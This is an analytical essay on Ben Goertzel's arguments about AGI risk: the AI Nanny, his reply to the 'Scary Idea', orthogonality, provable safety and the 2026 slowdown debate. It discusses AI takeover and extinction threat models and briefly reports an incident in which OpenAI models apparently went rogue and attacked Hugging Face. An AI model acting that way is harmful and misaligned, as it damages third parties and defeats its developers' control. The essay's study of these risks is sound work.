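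Even if the well-meaning developers win, an army could still build a harmful AI in another laboratory unless the beneficial AI had the power to prevent it.

### From babysitter to nanny

Goertzel describes an "extreme form" of the argument for giving AI this power, which holds that humans are too ethically unreliable to handle the technologies they are developing and must soon create benevolent AGIs to manage them. He asks, "Do we need an AI babysitter?" but doesn't answer. In 2004 he had considered a similar idea called "AI Big Brother", an AI dictator that would keep the peace and stop anyone from creating dangerous technology. He tentatively preferred then to build an AI with his own values and let it improve itself until it was vastly superintelligent.

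By 2011 Goertzel had moved "gradually and reluctantly" toward the idea of an AI babysitter, and that year he proposed an "AI Nanny" roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would control a massive force of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, prevent the development of technologies that threatened this work, and avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary.

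Goertzel's case rests on four factual premises: that nobody can practically halt technological progress, that small groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources, that humans are losing the ability to monitor these groups, and that an AI nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI that would predictably bring about a good Singularity. It also depends on the value judgment that very long or permanent limits on new technology are undesirable. Somebody who doesn't share his enthusiasm for growth could accept the factual premises and still prefer to keep the nanny.

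The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that if no Singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or AIs have abandoned the effort to create one. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) responds that building such a nanny is one plausible way this could happen, whether it delayed the Singularity or prevented it forever.

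The nanny also weakens the practical case for going further, because it would itself fight death and disease. Goertzel more or less accepts this, which is far from "bring it on". If someone solved the remaining problems after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, but he replies that nobody would be dying in the meantime if the nanny were working well, and that a little patience is a virtue.

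It is doubtful whether a nanny would be much easier to make safe. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI* cites an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making any advanced AI friendly. Goertzel's best reply is that a nanny wouldn't need to preserve its goals through radical self-improvement, which he considers a very thorny problem. But someone would still have to specify the goals correctly. He would tell the nanny to be open-minded about whether it had misinterpreted them, and he admits that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He says only "Oops" about the possibility that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch.

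Goertzel thinks putting the AI nanny in charge would take either unusual cooperation among the most powerful governments or one group imposing it on everyone else. He agrees that the idea is odious, but he says the same of government, which he thinks we need. The cooperative route conflicts with the argument from competition, which assumes we don't have cooperation on that scale. If governments could achieve it, they might be able to slow AI down without a nanny. If they couldn't, a team in a hurry might get there first, and Goertzel and Pitt point out that it could use a copy of the nanny's software to build a rapidly self-improving AGI instead.

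### Do hopes and fears change the outcome?

Goertzel thinks the outcome also depends on how people feel about it. He means this partly in a psychological and social sense, since people who believe they can do something often find ways to do it. He mentions research in which people did better at math problems after reading about a mathematician who shared their birthday. He also says that if a significant portion of humanity passionately wanted a positive Singularity within ten years, it would very probably happen.

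Nobody has tried this, but enthusiasm plausibly brings money, talent and speed. It is less clear that enthusiasm brings safety. A shared birthday may help someone persist with a math problem, but a confident engineer can overlook a flaw that a worried one would catch. Fear can also be a powerful motive, as Goertzel's account of the Manhattan Project shows. He allows for some of this, since he wants people to estimate risks coolly and save positive thinking for inventing ideas and carrying out plans, much as great athletes choose an approach rationally and then perform with complete faith in it.

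The speculative version relies on the biologist Rupert Sheldrake's idea of "morphogenetic fields", through which similar things would influence each other without any known physical signal. Goertzel suggests that if such fields physically exist, widespread expectations of doom or joy could affect the Singularity directly. He considers their existence an open question and thinks the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for psi. Even without the fields, he expects attitudes to influence the Singularity through ordinary social means, and the fields would only make that influence more dramatic.

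## How has Goertzel argued against AI doom since 2010, and how have critics answered?

In October 2010, three months after the Manifesto came out, Goertzel was arguing with people who hoped his work would fail. He had blogged about OpenCog, his open-source AGI project at the time, and many readers warned in the comments that anyone who built an AGI without first proving it friendly would in effect be killing everyone. One compared it to committing the Holocaust. They took their view from the Singularity Institute for AI, which had helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and whose leading thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky. Goertzel answered on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the IEET, James Hughes's institute, hosts on its website.

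### The Scary Idea

The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably bring the human race to an involuntary end. It is an early AI doom argument, meaning an argument that building superhuman AI by foreseeable methods would probably end in human extinction. Goertzel couldn't find a clear statement of the reasoning anywhere, so he put one together himself:

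1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values could quickly lose all respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely. This is a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, and humans would have little hope of stopping it.
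4. Unless it starts from a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect our right to exist.

He agreed that the argument makes sense if you accept the premises, but he doubted all four to some degree.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible". His only doubt was that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages harming others, and he wasn't confident of that either. In the Manifesto, he had already written that minds even vaguely like ours are probably a tiny subset of the possible ones, which supports the claim. But he had also written that a mind we create should be far easier for us to understand than a "random intelligent mind". He didn't use this second point in October, but it became his main reply in 2025, when he wrote that nobody will pick a mind at random and that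 people will create "mind children" who start out with some version of human values.

The wording is close enough to show that Goertzel had the contrast in mind by 2010. The claim is about how engineers work, and a person could accept it without caring about the cosmos. But being able to understand a mind doesn't make it friendly, and in the Manifesto he expects us to understand our creations well only shortly after we make them.

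Readers from the rationalist community thought the point about random selection missed the difficulty. Engineers will aim at a friendly mind, but they have to specify human values or somehow instil them, which is easy to get wrong. Programmers also aim at software that works, but the parts they haven't tested usually contain bugs, and nobody can fully test how a superhuman AI would treat people who can no longer stop it. On this view, the example of a random mind was meant to show how few possible minds would be friendly, not to predict that engineers would choose one at random.

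Goertzel replied to the fragility argument that human values seem fairly robust, since they have changed over the centuries, take many forms today and will go on evolving together with AGI. But all those variations occurred among humans, who share much the same brain, so they provide little evidence about a machine that lacks one important value altogether. His answer also depends on Cosmism more than it appears to, because someone who regards the drift of values as growth will worry less about where they end up.

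Later in the same post, he calls human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and says people grasp it largely through experience and empathy rather than words. He concludes that nobody can turn "friendliness" into a goal precise enough for a proof. His critics could use the same point to argue that nobody knows how to build a friendly AGI.

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that point to be fairly gradual. He has since become more definite about what comes afterwards. In a 2026 debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told Liron Shapira, the much more pessimistic host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he expects human-level AGI around 2029 and significantly superhuman AI six to twelve months later. He thinks an AGI could make itself ten or a hundred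 times more efficient just by rewriting its software. He says months rather than a week only because the AGI might be nervous about operating on its own brain.

This leaves very little time for the research on which his answer to the last premise depends, though it doesn't contradict what he wrote in 2010. He had no strong sense then of how likely a takeoff was to turn out badly, and he thought we would find out by experiment. He proposed that researchers build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics, and work towards a theory. Humanity could then decide together whether to go ahead, pause, or build the AI nanny. If the interesting changes happen within a year of human-level AGI, most of this work has to be done on systems much weaker than the ones people worry about.

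Goertzel's best point against the Institute was that showing something is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he was more worried that "nasty people" would use early AGIs for massive destruction, or would hastily build a superhuman one that did bad things of its own accord. He said these risks differ from the Scary Idea. But the second looks very much like it, except that a nasty person builds the AGI, and kind people can also fail to specify what they want.

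Goertzel countered these arguments by saying that delay would also do harm, because people die every day of diseases that AGI could help cure. He joked that anyone who holds back beneficial AGI for speculative reasons is "killing my grandma". Most people who have never heard of Cosmism would still find this argument compelling.

### Can anyone prove an AGI safe?

Goertzel also doubted that provable safety was feasible, for technical reasons independent of Cosmism. A safety proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer, but real computers obey physical laws that scientists keep revising. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with limited resources must be somewhat unpredictable. His own theoretical design, GOLEM, might provably keep its original goals, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

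Doubts about whether advanced AGI can be proven safe help Goertzel's case only if he also shows that such proof is unnecessary. If proof were both necessary and impossible, the sensible conclusion would be never to build advanced AGI.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. This does not provide certainty, because the guarantee depends on the quality of the model. Goertzel responded on 21 May 2024 with a post titled *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. His objections from 2010 apply mainly to the model and the specification, and he told Shapira that the bottleneck is formalising the relevant parts of the human world. He added that attempting this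 would be a very interesting research programme, but complained that people prefer to spend resources on copies of ChatGPT and killer robots.

### Mickey Mouse and the cosmos

Goertzel came closest to using Cosmism as a premise in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director. Both started from definitions that keep intelligence separate from goals. Goertzel measured intelligence by success at complex goals, much as in the Manifesto, so by his definition a machine could be brilliant while trying to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He still felt that this was a stupid goal, "somehow out of harmony with the Cosmos".

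Muehlhauser said he didn't know what that meant. He argued that the goal is stupid by human standards, but the machine doesn't have those standards. It would also be unlikely to drop the goal, since doing so would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses. His position is a version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence.

Goertzel replied that such a machine may not be possible. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would also rely on unconscious processes, which could make its goals drift as it dealt with the world. He then tried to define a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it interacted freely with the universe and could revise its goals based on experience. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and pointed out that the Institute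 had none for the opposite view.

The part about computation is an empirical claim, and it may well be true. The rest assumes that the universe favors better goals over worse ones, which is close to the Manifesto's view that drifting goals are part of how the universe evolves. Even if the machine dropped its Mickey Mouse goal, it might adopt another that is equally useless to us, and whatever made it drop the stupid goal could also make it drop a kind one.

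Muehlhauser did agree with Goertzel that the Institute had never set out its case clearly, answering "I have the same complaint". By 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued at book length, in *Superintelligence*, that advanced AI could be dangerous. In an article that shares the book's main title, Goertzel (2015) describes Bostrom as arguing that advanced AI is potentially a major existential risk and that governments should perhaps restrict its development to a few approved researchers. Goertzel had listed Bostrom in 2010 among the thinkers who didn't accept the Scary Idea. Strictly speaking, he may still have been right, because the Scary Idea treats disaster as nearly certain rather than as a major risk.

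### Do smarter minds have better values?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that doom was nearly certain if superhuman AI was built in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel replied on 1 October that year with *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, which he says has "largely the same upshot" as his 2010 post. He doesn't mention the Manifesto in the reply.

Goertzel's central claim is that intelligence and values develop together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also warmer, and humans have a broader compassion than most other mammals because they can empathise with creatures unlike themselves. But mammals also feed their young and many live in groups, so evolution had reasons to give them warmth that have nothing to do with general intelligence, and an AI has no such history. Goertzel also suggests in the Manifesto that whales and dolphins may be as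 intelligent as we are, and says that in our commercial fishing "we're murdering them". This is a counterexample to his claim, since people can evidently have a wide capacity for compassion and still kill other intelligent creatures when it suits them.

He also points out that training influences how large language models behave, and he takes this as a hint that machines can learn values. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that training shapes behavior without reliably producing the goals the trainers intended. They compare it to evolution, which shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, though humans then invented calorie-free sweeteners.

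Recent events are at least awkward for anyone who equates influencing AI with controlling it. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models reportedly went rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They nonetheless consider the claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious. One incident doesn't show that everyone will die, but it suggests that a company can train its models extensively and still not get the conduct it wants.

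In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading", but then agreed that it is probably true in principle. His objection is that only the combinations of intelligence and values people are likely to build matter, not every combination that could exist. Shapira accepted that.

Earlier in the debate, Goertzel had made a bigger concession. He said he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence that starts out nasty would probably become compassionate, but hadn't "quite managed to yet". He does think he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate one with the right architecture would probably stay compassionate. So by his own account, we can't count on intelligence to lead to good values, and much depends on how the machine starts out. When he said that builders should put care for sentient life near the centre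 of its goals, Shapira replied that this was a good statement of the alignment problem, and hard to do.

Shapira also worried that we share one "game board" with these machines, so that when they achieve their goals we may fail to achieve ours. Goertzel found this childish. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter at freeze tag, but that wasn't what his life was about, and he doubted that a superintelligence would care about winning either. But the comparison is reassuring because he loves his daughter, and the dispute is over whether a superintelligence would feel anything similar for us.

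### Raising the machine

Goertzel thinks how an AGI turns out will depend largely on its architecture, who owns it, and what work it does while learning. He would start it on education, healthcare and science rather than on profit or war. He compares this to raising children, which he says is "not that hard", having raised three who are now pleasant adults. Shapira asked how much of their compassion was innate. Goertzel agreed that children are born with the capacity for it and that engineers would have to build something similar into an AGI. He considers this a major engineering task, comparable to building a laptop or a bridge.

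Goertzel's own prototypes provide little evidence for or against his plan so far. OmegaClaw, a software agent that combines a language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code, sometimes disables itself or misunderstands what the user wants and confidently does the wrong thing. His team now has it test changes on a clone first. These failures don't refute his plan because, at the time of the debate, the team hadn't yet added the motivational system that is supposed to make the agent beneficial. There were also no successes to support the plan.

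A more serious gap in Goertzel's mathematics is that it offers no guarantees for the period he considers most dangerous, between human-level AGI and superintelligence. He expects that period to be dangerous because people will be fighting to control these systems for their own ends. Goertzel says he has found ways for a system above some threshold of intelligence to keep its goals stable as it modifies itself, because it could simulate the consequences of each change before making it. He hasn't found a way to prove this for a system that is only as intelligent as a human.

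Asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel said the question wasn't very useful and jokingly answered "π percent", because pi is a very nice number. Taken literally, 3.14 percent is about one chance in 32, or some 250 million expected deaths among eight billion people. He thought a figure below 0.01 percent would be optimistic even without AGI, given nuclear weapons and the people in charge of them. He may be right that nobody can calculate the number. But in 2010 he had criticised others for going from "possible" to "likely" without an argument, and the same objection applies to anyone who calls doom unlikely without being able to estimate the odds.

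He also overstates his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares when he accuses them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. As a reader pointed out under the 2025 post, their claim is about superintelligence built with anything like current technology, which they say engineers grow rather than craft. Goertzel doesn't think language models alone will lead to AGI either, and he prefers Hyperon partly because he expects it to be more capable of deliberate good. It is unclear whether his approach differs enough to avoid their argument, since OmegaClaw still gets much of its ability from an ordinary language model.

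### Many builders or few

Goertzel's other safeguard is decentralisation. He says doom scenarios usually assume a single builder. He argues that an AGI is less likely to end up with a narrow and destructive goal if thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it. He compares this to open-source software, which is often safer than closed software.

Open-source software is safer mainly because many people can find and repair its flaws, but that works only if people survive a flaw long enough to repair it. Openness also lets anyone copy the code and remove the safeguards, which would put early AGI in the hands of the nasty people Goertzel feared most in 2010. And if nobody knows how to specify human values, having many contributors may not solve that problem.

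Shapira couldn't see how so many people with superhuman machines would keep each other in balance. Goertzel answered that the machines would probably merge into a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind, because they could exchange thoughts directly and would solve more problems by cooperating. The word, which he says Yudkowsky invented for him, also appears in the Manifesto, so this part of the debate continues one of the book's ideas. But he accepted that a mindplex could be malevolent, so cooperation among the machines would not guarantee cooperation with humans.

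Goertzel's political case is stronger. For the dangerous years after the first AGI, he sees a choice between many groups having their own AGIs and a few leaders, such as Trump, Xi and Putin, having one each. He doesn't expect a wise world government to emerge in time. People who aren't Cosmists could still find this argument persuasive. But it addresses tyranny more than extinction, and spreading AGI widely could reduce the risk of tyranny while increasing the risk of extinction.

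Shapira also asked Goertzel whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research. Goertzel said he would, because he thinks his own team will get there first anyway. This repeats the argument from competition and is open to the same objection.

### The call to slow down

By September 2026, people inside the leading AI companies were giving the warnings. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both it and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published days later, Anthropic's chief executive still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years,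 but he wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026).

Goertzel (2026) responded on 14 September with *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. He is more sympathetic to those he criticizes here than he was to Yudkowsky, because they are practical people who work on real systems. He agrees that the risks are real and that we are proceeding without adequate care. But he thinks their sincere worry is mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism.

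He explains the mixture with a theory of human nature in which evolution made us partly selfish and partly loyal to small groups, and life among millions of strangers upset the balance. We cover up the resulting conflicts with flattering stories about our motives. He sees evil as something that happens to a system rather than a type of person. In his view, any mind has one drive to preserve its boundaries and another to go beyond what it has been, and it turns bad when either becomes too strong, usually while competing with others for limited resources. He says this has happened to him more than once.

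These two drives resemble the Manifesto's concern with keeping a continuous self while growing. But Goertzel credits the theory of open-ended intelligence by David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, and Viktoras Veitas, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that he took the drives from his own book. The theory is philosophical rather than empirical, but the charge of self-interest doesn't depend on it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar charge just by observing that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

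Amodei could be right about the risks whatever his motives are. Goertzel has interests too, since he is raising money for a rival AGI project, and he says that his own motives are mixed in the same way to some extent. Goertzel's theory of evil also gives Amodei some unintended support. If people and companies usually fall out of balance because they compete for limited resources, that is a reason to want less of a race to build AGI. Goertzel told Shapira that the outcome he least wants is an American and a Chinese AGI each modifying itself as fast as possible to outdo the other.
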